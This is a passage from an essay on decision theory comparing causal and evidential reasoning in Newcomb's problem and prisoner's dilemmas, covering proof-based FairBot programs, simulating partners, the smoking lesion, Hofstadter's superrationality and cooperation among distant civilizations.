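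How large k has to be is still unknown, and Levine (2026) lists the question among the open problems for mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety*. But Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, formalised the theory in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, and confirmed that bounded FairBots cooperate with each other when the budget is large. They did not run the programs, because trying every possible string up to the limit is impractical. Critch and colleagues note that the order of the search makes no difference to the theorem, so a programmer could have the program try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second.

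A program that would cooperate can also fail to get cooperation in return because its partner can't find the proof within its budget. Critch and colleagues expect this to happen with tangled code. Duclaux and colleagues give an example with very short code. Their program searches for a proof that its opponent is one particular program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. FairBot is a different program, so the search fails and the program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own budget, that the other program's search will fail. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an unsolved problem about the lengths of proofs.

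### What FairBot gives a causal reasoner

Suppose the reasoner's partner is a FairBot with a large budget and access to the reasoner's code, and the reasoner knows this. The first of the four conditions for the simulation route requires the partner's decision process to contain an instance of the reasoner. FairBot decides by generating strings and checking whether they are valid proofs. A successful proof can deal only with the few lines of code that determine the reasoner's output, so FairBot need not carry out the reasoner's deliberation.

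Without a simulated instance of the reasoner, the other three conditions have nothing to apply to, so p is 0. The causal value of cooperating in the running example is then 0 × 3 − 1 × 2 = −2. Cooperating has the same value against a partner who chooses at random, even though FairBot cooperates only if the reasoner does.

The only other number an evidential reasoner needs is the probability q that FairBot finds a proof if the reasoner cooperates. If the reasoner defects, FairBot certainly defects, so the correlation shift d equals q. Cooperating yields 3q on average and defecting yields 2, so the evidential reasoner cooperates if q exceeds 2/3. If the reasoner's code is simple enough that FairBot is sure to find the proof, cooperating yields 1 more than defecting. The reliability R is 1 if the reasoner defects and q if it cooperates, so FairBot's only possible mistake is to defect against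 a cooperator.

Suppose the reasoner is itself a program that calculates the causal value of each act and performs the better one. It outputs "defect". FairBot looks for a proof that the reasoner will cooperate, finds none and defects too, so both authors get 2. FairBot needs no proof that the reasoner will defect, because it defects by default. If the reasoner's program had been the single instruction "cooperate", its author would have got 3. The reasoner also can't hedge by cooperating 99% of the time, as it could against Neal's Predictor with three simulations. No proof exists that such a program will cooperate, so FairBot defects unless the reasoner is certain to cooperate.

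A partner could also act on a probability estimate instead of a proof. Levine describes logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them, and suggests that a program might use it to estimate whether its opponent will cooperate. If the program bases this estimate on general patterns, without running the reasoner's code, the estimate also contains no instance of the reasoner, and p is again 0.

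### A partner that runs the reasoner's code

A program can also predict its opponent by running the opponent's code and copying the result. Two programs that do this to each other never stop, because each run starts another. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes the solution Oesterheld published in 2019, the ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each run has probability ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. With ε = 0.05, it contains 20 runs on average.

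The simulation route is available against this partner. With probability 1 − ε, the partner runs the reasoner's program and copies its output, so the first two conditions hold. The simulated program receives the same input as the original, the partner's source code, so it has no evidence that it is a simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, make the same observation about their generalisation of Oesterheld's program. They compare a simulated program to a player in a repeated game who can't tell which round is the last, since the game may end after any round.

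With ε = 0.05, the partner simulates with probability 0.95, so p is 0.95/1.95, or about 0.487, for a thirder and 0.475 for a halfer. Both exceed the threshold of 2/5. The table assumes that the reasoner cares about the original's payoff and that FairBot finds the proof if the reasoner cooperates.

| Partner | p (thirder) | Causal value of cooperating (thirder) | Causal value of cooperating (halfer) | Evidential value of cooperating |
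|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 0 | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot, ε = 0.05 | 0.487 | +0.44 | +0.38 | +0.85 |

If ε is too large, the partner cooperates outright so often that defecting does better than cooperating. An author who submits a program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 2 otherwise, or 2 + 3ε on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. With these payoffs, two ε-grounded FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3. A causal thirder who is already in the game stops cooperating at the same value of ε, and a halfer stops at 1/5.

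Oesterheld's main result is that his simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. Let Q be the sentence "the simulating program cooperates". If Q is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and the simulating program then cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves Q. In this match the simulating program usually runs FairBot, but FairBot doesn't run the simulating program. A causal reasoner would therefore cooperate with the simulating program and defect against FairBot. Yet both programs cooperate with a reasoner whose cooperation is easy to prove. Against a defector, FairBot always defects and the simulating program defects 95% of the time.

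Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible, whereas a partner can run one without understanding it. So a reasoner whose code is opaque has some reason to think that a partner who predicts it well has run it. A reasoner with short, clear code has much less reason to think so, because the partner could have predicted it by proof.

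### Proofs that copy out a run

The difference between proving and simulating is less sharp than these examples suggest. Duclaux and colleagues remark that a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. A proof can also be a simulation, because one way to prove that a program outputs "cooperate" is to write down its complete state at the start and after each step, ending with its output, and check that each state follows from the one before.

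If the partner produces such a transcript of the reasoner's deliberation by calculating each state from the last, it is running the reasoner's program and recording the steps. An instance of the reasoner then exists, and the simulation route applies as it does to Oesterheld's program. If the partner uses a shortcut that skips the whole deliberation, no instance exists. A proof can also combine the two methods, for example by proving a general fact about the first million steps and calculating the last thousand one by one. If the reasoner weighs its choice in those last steps, a reasoner at that stage may be the instance in the proof. If the partner calculates only the early steps, the part of the reasoner that it runs never reaches an output that could cause anything.

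Whether an instance of the reasoner exists is harder to decide with FairBot, which doesn't calculate the transcript. It generates strings in a fixed order and tests each one. These might include the correct transcript, along with many false ones in which some state doesn't follow from the one before. If the correct transcript does appear, its later states are written out before anything has checked the earlier ones. An instance of the reasoner then exists if checking every step amounts to carrying it out, but not if a mind's earlier states must produce its later ones. Functionalism doesn't clearly settle the matter, and CDT doesn't help.

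A causal reasoner can justify one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if it even slightly suspects that the predictor's proof contains an instance of itself, but to justify cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, it would have to think this likely.

The reasoner can often rule out a transcript by its length. A simple computer that has run for t steps may have written t symbols in its memory, so a proof that copies out the entire memory after every step can take about t²/2 symbols. The discussion of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, includes a similar estimate, though the person who made it was unsure how much the proof steps in between would add. On this estimate, a budget of a billion characters covers about 45,000 steps. Even a transcript that recorded only what changed would need at least one character per step, so it could cover at most a billion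 steps. A reasoner that knows this budget, and knows it has already run for more than a billion steps, can conclude that no complete transcript of its deliberation appears in the partner's search.

When two identical FairBots cooperate, the proof they find can't be a complete transcript of either program's run. Both programs find the same proof and read all of it, so a complete transcript would include that reading and be longer than the proof.

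### A predictor weaker than the agent

In the cases so far, the partner had enough computing power to analyse the reasoner thoroughly. Gary Drescher posed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the Predictor, and Slepnev presented it in *Example decision theory problem* under the name "agent simulates predictor". The Predictor has too little computing power to run the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent can run the Predictor's whole program before choosing.

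Suppose the Predictor can run a million steps of computation and the agent can run a trillion, and the agent takes whichever option it can prove will pay more. The outcome follows in four steps.

1. The agent runs the Predictor's program and finds out how much money is in the opaque box. Call the amount X.
2. It can now prove that one-boxing yields X and that two-boxing yields X + $1,000.
3. It takes both boxes.
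4. The Predictor can foresee all this without knowing X, because the first three steps are the same whatever X is. It needs only a short argument about how the agent works, together with the assumption that the agent's proofs don't contradict one another. It predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the Predictor might have one-boxed and received $1,000,000, so the extra computing power left the stronger agent worse off.

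The simulation route requires the Predictor to simulate the agent, but here the agent simulates the Predictor. The agent can verify that the Predictor isn't simulating its whole deliberation, because a deliberation of a trillion steps can't fit into a computation of a million. The Predictor could run the beginning of that deliberation, but the run would never reach a choice and would have no output to cause anything, so for the agent, p is 0.

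An evidential reasoner does no better once it has run the Predictor. It then knows what the opaque box contains, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, and d is 0. The philosophy graduate student in the oracle story is in the same position. An evidential reasoner that expected this could decline to run the Predictor, and would then still have a reason to one-box.

Alternatively, someone could build an agent that takes only the opaque box, whatever its simulation of the Predictor shows. The Predictor can prove this in a few lines, so it puts the million in the box. When the agent runs the Predictor, it finds the box full and leaves the $1,000 behind. At that moment, both EDT and CDT recommend taking the $1,000 as well. The same reasoning applies to a reasoner powerful enough to work out in advance whether a bounded FairBot will cooperate.

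### Choosing a program and choosing an act

An author who has not yet submitted a program can influence a partner who predicts by proof. The partner receives the code, searches for a proof about it and then acts, so the author's choice of program causes the partner's act in the ordinary way, and CDT can account for this influence. The table shows what an author receives in the running example, assuming that any FairBot has a sufficient budget.

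| Program handed in | Partner is FairBot | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Always defect | 2 | 2 | 5 |

FairBot never does worse than the program that always cooperates. Compared with the program that always defects, it scores 1 higher if the partner is a FairBot and 2 lower if the partner always cooperates. A causal reasoner choosing among these three programs should therefore submit FairBot if it thinks its partner is more than twice as likely to be a FairBot as a program that always cooperates.

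Duclaux and colleagues found something similar with a larger selection of programs. They worked out how eight programs would play against one another and calculated the equilibria for authors choosing among them. Some equilibria led to mutual defection, but in every equilibrium with full cooperation, both authors submitted the bounded FairBot with a probability of at least 1/9. No other program appeared in all of these equilibria. In simulated populations where successful programs spread, every randomly chosen starting population ended in full cooperation. This result may depend on which programs are included, since in one larger selection 97.5% of populations ended that way. But the authors in this model care only about the payoffs that their choice of program brings about, and cooperation can still be worth choosing for them.

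CDT runs into difficulty once the partner has the code. Critch imagines two FairBots running on separate computers in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment. What one program prints has no effect on what the other prints, so judged by its effects alone, printing "defect" would be better for either program because its author would get 5 instead of 3.

Critch replies that this reasoning is misplaced, because no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it. If a program will defect, there is no proof that it will cooperate, so FairBot defects too. He concludes that the result is a reason to rethink what an optimal decision is for an algorithm whose source code others can read.

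A defender of CDT can accept every step of this argument except the conclusion. No program gets 5 from FairBot, and that is a good reason to submit one kind of program rather than another. But the causal theorist holds that by the time a reasoner acts, the partner's proof search has either ended or is running beyond the reasoner's influence. Only the effects of the act itself then matter, and cooperating causes a loss of 2. On this view, FairBot rewards programs for the kind of program they are, and a reasoner can regret being the wrong kind without having chosen wrongly. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a choice should count as settling what the partner did when the partner has proved its outcome.

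A causal reasoner that foresees the problem can rewrite itself to cooperate with FairBots before its partner reads its code. CDT recommends doing so whenever the gain outweighs the drawbacks of rewriting. The change must be binding and visible in the code that the partner reads. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when players can always change what they will do without changing anything the other can observe, choosing a program leads to the same outcomes as choosing an act directly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is then that both defect. Most people are in roughly this position with one another, since they can change their minds without leaving a visible trace.

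## Partners who are alike through common origins or convergent evolution

A partner who reads the reasoner's code responds to it, so the reasoner can influence the partner by changing the code before the partner reads it. When a partner merely thinks the way the reasoner does and hasn't read its code, their choices match because of how each of them came to think that way.

Partners can be alike through a common cause or through convergence. Two choices have a common cause if some past factor influenced both and neither influences the other. Identical twins, for example, share their genes and usually much of their upbringing, and two strangers may once have had the same teacher. Convergence occurs when separate histories lead to similar reasoning. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes largely independently because such eyes solve the same problem. Two minds may likewise arrive at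 the same argument because they face the same question. Most pairs of people are probably alike for both reasons.

A common cause usually lies too far in the past for anyone to influence. Cooper and colleagues mention a Predictor who bases the prediction on the chooser's DNA at birth. Even if the chooser settles her policy decades before she sees the boxes, under CDT she should plan to take both, because her DNA was already fixed. Similarly, a twin's resolution at age ten to always cooperate with her sister has no effect on what her sister does unless her sister hears about it.

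### Another person as an imperfect replica

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the prisoners' dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, turned Newcomb's problem into the prisoners' dilemma one step at a time, starting with a chooser who gets a million if and only if someone predicts that she will decline a thousand.

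1. The prediction need not come first. What matters is that her choice can't affect it, so it could also come during the choice or afterwards.
2. Nobody needs to predict anything. It is enough for the million to depend on a process whose outcome could support a prediction, even if a machine pays out automatically.
3. One such process is to make a replica of the chooser, put it in the same situation, and pay the million if and only if the replica declines its thousand.
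4. The replica can be crude. Lewis allowed for a small working model or beads on an abacus as well as an atom-for-atom duplicate.
5. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same situation. The chooser now gets her million if and only if her fellow prisoner declines a thousand, which is the prisoner's dilemma.

Lewis also calculated how accurate a replica must be for the puzzle to arise. He averaged the probability that the replica's choice matches the chooser's if she takes the thousand and the probability that it matches if she declines. EDT and CDT disagree whenever this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller sum divided by the larger. This gives the same thresholds as before, 0.5005 for Newcomb's sums and 5/6 in the running example.

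The probability that a fellow prisoner makes the same choice as you can be very different depending on whether you cooperate or defect, because nobody adjusts the prisoner's choices to make the two probabilities equal, as a Predictor can by randomising. Neal considers a case in which the probability of a match is 0.2 for someone who declines the thousand and 0.9 for someone who takes it. Declining then doubles the chance of the million from 10% to 20%, which is reason enough for an evidential reasoner to decline, although she will probably get nothing. He suspects that people would more readily cooperate with such a partner than one-box against such a Predictor.

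Lewis calls the replica's part in this a simulation, but the reasoner knows which of the two prisoners she is, so p is 0. Lewis himself reasoned causally. He would defect no matter how alike the partners were or how certain they were of deciding alike, because his partner's choice doesn't depend on his. Some people dismissed Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to teach anything, but he replied that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

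### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

Lewis remarked in a footnote that partners may be alike because they are both rational or because they are irrational in the same way. The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985), in *Sanity and Survival*, argued for cooperation from rationality alone. In 1983, for his column in *Scientific American*, he had asked twenty friends by letter to each choose C for "cooperate" or D for "defect". Each friend's choice would be their move against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator would get $5 and leave the cooperator with nothing. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95. The friends were not to consult one another, and each was to aim only to win as much money as possible.

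Five of the first seven players defected. One of them, Sidney Nagel, had lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, since his choice would not affect anyone else's. Martin Gardner also defected, and compared the problem to Newcomb's. One of the two cooperators had tossed a coin. In the end, fourteen players defected and six cooperated, so each defector received $43 and each cooperator $15. Hofstadter had expected a different result, because he thought the following argument would occur to people as bright as his friends.

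1. If reasoning alone settles the answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same one. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, and neither influences the other.
2. Therefore all rational players will cooperate or all will defect.
3. Each player does better if all cooperate, so the rational choice is to cooperate.

He called players who reason this way superrational. Fourny (2017) describes this using the payoff table. A superrational player facing another looks only at the diagonal, where both make the same choice, because she believes that if she had chosen differently, the other would have too. In the running example, she compares 3 with 2 and cooperates.

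A causal theorist can accept the first two steps and still reject the third. If defecting is rational, as Lewis believed, then all rational players defect and get $19 each, as the second step allows. They would all be better off if cooperating were rational, but that doesn't show that it is. The third step works only if a player may treat her own choice as settling everyone's, which is what the two sides disagree about.

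The argument also depends on the player being unsure what rationality requires. If she already knows this and is certain that her partner is rational, she knows what her partner will do before she acts. Her own act then gives her no further evidence about her partner's choice, so d is 0.

Real players are also not all rational in the same way. A contributor to *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that a player should regard herself as choosing only for those who reason as she does. Cooperating then earns her more only if that group is large enough. Suppose that k of the nineteen others will make the same choice as the player, and that m of the rest will cooperate anyway. Cooperating earns her 3(k + m) dollars. Defecting earns her $5 from each of the m players who cooperate anyway and $1 from each of the others, so cooperating earns more if 3k > 19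 + m. She therefore needs at least seven like-minded others if everyone else defects, and ten if everyone else cooperates. The contributor concluded that defecting would have been correct in 1983, because none of the friends had reasoned in this way.

A causal reasoner would still defect with nineteen like-minded players. Their letters don't depend on hers, and defecting earns her $1 more against each defector and $2 more against each cooperator.

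### A Predictor who makes one prediction for everybody

Neal thinks that the prisoner's dilemma, unlike Newcomb's problem, involves no prediction about the individual. If Sue is a rough simulation of her fellow embezzler Alice, she simulates any other embezzler of the same type equally well. He therefore compares the dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem that he devised.

In this version, the Predictor never examines the participant. It estimates q, the proportion of the population that takes one box, and puts the million in everyone's opaque box if q is above a half and in nobody's if q is below a half. Participants learn a number R and know that q is either R or 1 − R, but not which. The Predictor finds a suitable q by practising on deceived people, as in the category method.

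Suppose R is 0.8, and a participant who thinks herself typical gives equal probability to q = 0.8 and q = 0.2. If q is 0.8 she has an 80% chance of being a one-boxer, and if q is 0.2 she has a 20% chance. By Bayes' rule, if she one-boxes, the probability that q is 0.8 becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If she two-boxes, it becomes 0.2. One-boxing therefore has an evidential value of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000, the same as against a Predictor who had studied her and was right 80% of the time.

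Neal points out that the one-boxers' usual taunt to two-boxers, "If you're so clever, why aren't you rich?", fails here. If anyone gets the million, everyone does, so the two-boxers in any population always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The one-boxers expect to be rich because they take their own choice as a sign of what the majority chose, and they are rich when they are the majority.

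Something must explain why one person's choice is evidence of the majority's. If the population is Toronto's, the explanation might be the climate, shared genes, or a book that many people bought at the same shop, and the participant can't list all the possibilities. Neal argues that she doesn't need to, because whatever the common causes are, they have already influenced the Predictor's sample, and taking both boxes adds $1,000.

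### What Alice's choice tells her about Sue

Suppose Alice and Sue both come from a population of embezzlers in which a fraction q would cooperate by leaving the $1,000,000 payment to the other in place. Alice doesn't know q, and she knows nothing else about how Sue decides. Her own choice is one more observation of how people in this population behave, so if she cooperates, she should raise her estimate of q and therefore her probability that Sue cooperates.

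Neal works out the size of this change for the case where Alice's beliefs about q follow a Beta(a, a) distribution. This family of probability distributions is symmetrical around 1/2, and a larger a means that she is surer that q is close to 1/2. Roughly speaking, it represents what she would know if she had already seen 2a embezzlers, half of whom cooperated. After she cooperates, her expected value for q is (a + 1)/(2a + 1), and after she defects, it is a/(2a + 1). The shift from 1/2 in either direction is

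δ = 1/(4a + 2).

The correlation shift d is 1/(2a + 1). With Alice's sums, cooperating is worthwhile for an evidential reasoner if d is above 0.001, which for whole numbers means that a is below 500. EDT would recommend cancelling the payment only if she had seen the equivalent of 1,000 embezzlers. CDT recommends cancelling it for any value of a.

The running example has less lopsided stakes, and the same evidence goes much less far.

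| a | What Alice believes about q | d | Evidential value of cooperating, Alice's sums | Evidential value of cooperating, running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all choose alike, but she doesn't know which way | 0.833 | +$832,333 | +0.50 |
| 1 | Every value is equally likely | 0.333 | +$332,333 | −1.00 |
| 10 | As if she had seen 20 people, evenly split | 0.048 | +$46,619 | −1.86 |
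| 499 | As if she had seen 998 people, evenly split | 0.001 | +$1 | −2.00 |
| 500 | As if she had seen 1,000 people, evenly split | 0.001 | −$1 | −2.00 |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, an evidential reasoner cooperates only if a is below 1/4, which means she must think it likely that the population is close to unanimous. Belonging to the same population as one's partner is therefore a weak reason to cooperate unless the gain from cooperation is far larger than the sacrifice. The reason also becomes weaker as she learns more about the population. If Alice knew q exactly, her choice would give her no evidence about Sue's, even if the same childhood experiences had shaped them both.

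In Neal's analysis, if embezzlers from a single population meet at random, cooperators end up poorer than defectors by exactly the amount they gave up. Cooperators can end up richer only if there are several groups with different proportions of cooperators, and people meet others from their own group. An example is two equally large groups, one with 95% cooperators and the other with 5%.

| | Cooperators' average payoff | Defectors' average payoff |
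|---|---|---|
| Group with 95% cooperators | 2.85 | 4.85 |
| Group with 5% cooperators | 0.15 | 2.15 |
| Both groups together | 2.715 | 2.285 |

Defectors do better by 2 in each group, but cooperators do better by 0.43 overall, because most cooperators are in the group where partners usually cooperate. An evidential reasoner who doesn't know her group uses the bottom row. A causal reasoner uses the upper rows, because her choice can't move her from one group to the other. Neal takes the causal side, and regards the feeling that something is wrong with defecting as a moral intuition, an objection to the assumption that the players care only about money. That may explain some of the feeling, but an evidential reasoner also has a selfish reason to cooperate, since cooperators do better overall.

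### The smoking lesion

To persuade people who would cooperate, Neal starts from a case in which almost everyone agrees with CDT. Susan enjoys smoking, which doesn't cause cancer in her world. But a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, so smokers get cancer more often. Neal knows of nobody who thinks Susan should give up smoking.

The case has the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma between people whose choices have a common cause. Smoking corresponds to defecting, since it brings a small, certain benefit. Good health corresponds to the partner's cooperation, a large benefit that Susan's choice is evidence of but doesn't affect. If she values smoking at 2 and avoiding cancer at 3, EDT recommends abstaining when the probability of avoiding cancer given that she abstains exceeds the probability given that she smokes by more than 2/3. At face value, EDT gives the answer here that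 almost everyone rejects.

Neal argues that anyone who would smoke in Susan's place should also defect against Sue, because in both cases the correlation comes only from uncertainty about a common cause. If Alice knew every influence she and Sue share, she would cancel the payment whatever those influences were, so she should also cancel it without knowing them. He thinks people miss this because Susan's story has a single lesion, which is easy to picture as present or absent, whereas real partners share countless influences. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in food, religion, books and family ties. Bowling scores there might predict people's choices in Newcomb's problem, and nobody could say exactly why.

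### The tickle defence and shared deliberation

Defenders of EDT usually reply that their theory also implies that Susan should smoke. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this reply, known as the tickle defence, in the early 1980s. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire for cigarettes, the "tickle". Susan can notice this desire before she decides, and she can already infer from it that she probably has the lesion. Smoking then gives her no further evidence of the lesion, so she has no reason to forgo the pleasure.

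The same reasoning applies to partners with a shared inclination. Suppose that half of all pairs are inclined to cooperate and half to defect (the two groups from the previous table), and that each person follows her inclination 95% of the time. Before a person examines her inclination, d is 0.81, and cooperating is worth +0.43 to an evidential reasoner. If she then notices that she is inclined to cooperate, she knows that her partner will cooperate with 95% probability whatever she does. Then d is 0, cooperating is worth −2, and EDT recommends defecting too.

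Neal finds this defence "perhaps too clever" and doubts that it is why people think Susan should smoke. He also describes a version in which she has no tickle to notice. Everyone desires cigarettes and knows the facts about the lesion, which works by making people more likely to adopt a decision rule that recommends smoking. The philosopher Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, rejects such a case as absurd, because a realistic lesion would also make people smoke who had never heard of decision theory, and so could not work through their views on it. Neal answers that one can stipulate that everyone has heard of it. Eells had objected that all rational people use the correct rule, whether or not they have the lesion. The reply is that careful thinkers have held incompatible views on Newcomb's problem for decades, so some of them must be making a mistake.

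In this version EDT tells Susan to abstain. Neal thinks this leads to absurd behaviour if she can pay a small sum to learn whether she has the lesion, because EDT would have her pay and then smoke whatever the answer. With the two groups of partners, an evidential reasoner would pay up to 0.785 to learn her group. Without the information she cooperates and expects 2.715. With it she defects in either case and expects (4.85 + 2.15)/2 = 3.5. A causal reasoner defects without the information and pays nothing.

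Ahmed had already answered a similar argument about a genetic test. Before the test, the act is a symptom of something the agent cares about, and afterwards it isn't, so she faces two different problems and may rationally choose differently in them. He adds that assuming otherwise would beg the question against EDT. His reply is consistent, but it commits him to paying for information that will lead to the same act whatever it turns out to be, and many people will see that as a drawback of his view.

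Ahmed's own argument that the two theories really conflict in the prisoner's dilemma concerns partners who deliberate in the same way. Suppose that Alice's deliberation involves some chance, so that the same beliefs, desires and initial leanings can end in either choice. If Sue's mind works through the problem in the same way and tends to reach the same choice, Alice can examine all her inclinations without learning what Sue will do. She would have to know how her own deliberation ends, and she finds that out only by deciding, so the correlation survives. If each matches the other 99% of the time from any starting point, d remains 0.98, and cooperating is worth +0.94 to an evidential reasoner who has examined all her inclinations. Neal agrees that the theories conflict here, though he finds it odd that Ahmed accepts a common cause that works through deliberation for prisoners and not for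 smokers.

The tickle defence still has supporters. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger studies models in which an agent's beliefs and leanings change as she deliberates. Other theorists had used such models against the defence, but he argues that, on an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, it works for some deliberative processes. He presents this as a modest proposal. How widely it applies depends on how much the agent still learns from her final decision. If Alice is almost certain, before she acts, that she will defect, she has already revised her opinion of Sue, and the act adds little evidence. If she remains undecided until the end, as Ahmed imagines, the act itself gives her the evidence about Sue.

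### Which argument fits which likeness

Partners who share only tastes or first impulses are in the same position as Susan in the original lesion case. If they know themselves well, the tickle defence works for them, and evidential and causal decision theory both recommend defecting. Neal's comparison with the lesion is most convincing for partners like these.

For partners from the same population, EDT's recommendation depends on what the reasoner knows about other people. Her own choice is only one observation, so EDT recommends cooperating only if she has few others or the stakes are very uneven. The correlation can even count against an act that would otherwise help her. Neal gives the example of a voter who is tolerant, which makes her a liberal, and also conscientious, a trait more common among conservatives. If her decision to vote is evidence of what conscientious people will do,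 it is evidence that conservatives will turn out. EDT can then recommend staying home even when voting takes almost no effort.

Ahmed's reply holds for partners who share a whole process of deliberation, as near-identical twins might, because nothing they can learn about themselves, except the decision itself, removes the correlation. But the reply doesn't show that correlation without influence is a reason to act, so a causal theorist can accept it and still defect.

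The lesion argument is weakest when partners are alike through convergence. Susan can imagine learning that she has the lesion, and Alice can imagine learning which group she belongs to. But two players who independently work through Hofstadter's argument may have no past factor in common that explains the match. They are alike because they follow the same reasoning, and each can learn its conclusion only by working through it. The causal theorist can't ask such a player to imagine learning the common cause. He can only ask her to imagine learning her partner's choice, and he is then relying on Lewis's original argument that the partner will cooperate or not regardless of what she does. That argument may be right, but the agreement about Susan no longer supports it.

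The weak point is still the reliability of such convergence. Hofstadter sent the same letter to twenty people he considered about equally bright, and they split fourteen to six.

### Exact twins and coloured shoes

The simulation route fails for all these partners because they know which of the two people they are, but an exact duplicate may not know. Suppose someone copies Anna atom for atom overnight, and the two wake in identical rooms, each remembering Anna's life. Each must play the prisoner's dilemma against the other, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0. The duplicate's deliberation runs Anna's own decision process, and its output determines what the duplicate does. Neither woman can tell whether she is the original. The first three of the four conditions for the simulation route therefore hold, although nobody has simulated anyone.

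The result depends on whose payoff she cares about. Suppose each cares only about the payoff of the person now deliberating, whoever that is. Whether she is the original or the duplicate, cooperating lowers her own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3. Cooperating is therefore worth −2 to her, even if she is unsure which one she is.

Suppose instead that both care only about what the original receives. If the woman deliberating is the original, cooperating loses her 2. If she is the duplicate, cooperating causes the original to gain 3. With a probability of 1/2 for each, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = +0.5, the same as against a partner who runs a simulation. But the assumption is harder to justify for a duplicate than for a simulation. A simulation never spends money, so it has no payoff of its own to compete with the original's. The duplicate has her own payoff and a life ahead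 of her, so it is unclear why she should sacrifice her payoff for the original's.

Now suppose the original wears red shoes, the duplicate wears blue shoes, and both have been told what the colours mean. The table gives the value of cooperating in each case. For the evidential reasoner, the two women match with a reliability of 0.99.

| | Doesn't know who she is | Red shoes (original) | Blue shoes (duplicate) |
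|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, cares about her own payoff | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Causal, cares about the original's payoff | +0.5 | −2 | +3 |
| Evidential, cares about her own payoff | +0.94 | +0.94 | +0.94 |

The +0.5 was the average of two different situations, and each woman can now tell from the shoes which one she is in. The original knows that she would bear the loss from cooperating, so she no longer has a causal reason to do it. The duplicate has a reason only if she still puts the original's interests first, and that would be an equally good reason to help someone quite unlike her. If each looks after herself, as players in the standard dilemma do, both defect and get 2 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

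The correlation between two such self-interested women is as strong as before, because the colour of their shoes plays no part in their reasoning about the dilemma. In Cooper and colleagues' terms, the women were exact copies, with the same observations, and are now only "decision theoretic" copies, who see different things but still act alike. The LessWrong post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that only the way players make such decisions matters, so two players who make them identically should cooperate even if they differ in height or in the food they like, and even if each is only 99% sure of the match. Functional decision theory agrees with EDT here, because it holds that one chooses the output of a decision function and so everything that depends on that output.

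Leslie (1991) tried to give such partners something close to influence over each other. He imagined a universe with two halves, in which he has an exact double who is bound to do whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he can throw a stone at one in his own. He called this "quasi-causing" and conceded that it isn't true causation, but held that it is just as good for getting things done. Lewis, whose paper was Leslie's starting point, would not have accepted that the difference is unimportant. The throw also guarantees a result only if the double is exact. Ordinary twins match only some of the time, and they have different names, memories and bodies, so a causal reasoner can always tell himself from his twin.

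## Cooperation among distant civilizations that never model one another

Leslie's exact double lived in the other half of an imaginary universe. If the real universe is large enough, it contains many civilizations that are not exact doubles of anyone but reason much as people on Earth do about some questions. Most are too far apart for any signal to pass between them, so they cannot affect one another. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that they should still cooperate by promoting one another's goals. He called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, and researchers now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds. According to CLR's *Overview*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of this work, the subject is not one of the group's current research priorities.

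### The premises

Oesterheld starts from a variant of Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends. Each player who cooperates adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, and each player who defects adds $5 to her own. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, yet a player always gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. He thinks distant civilizations are in the same position, except that their payoffs depend on how well their goals are met instead of how much money they receive.

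1. The universe, or a collection of universes, contains very many civilizations that can't influence one another.
2. Some of them decide about this kind of cooperation in a similar way, so one civilization's decision is evidence about what others decide.
3. They have different goals, and they care about what happens in places they will never see.
4. Each can sometimes do a lot for the others' goals at a small cost to its own.
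5. A civilization that promotes the others' goals can therefore expect more of them to promote its own, and it should give their goals weight.

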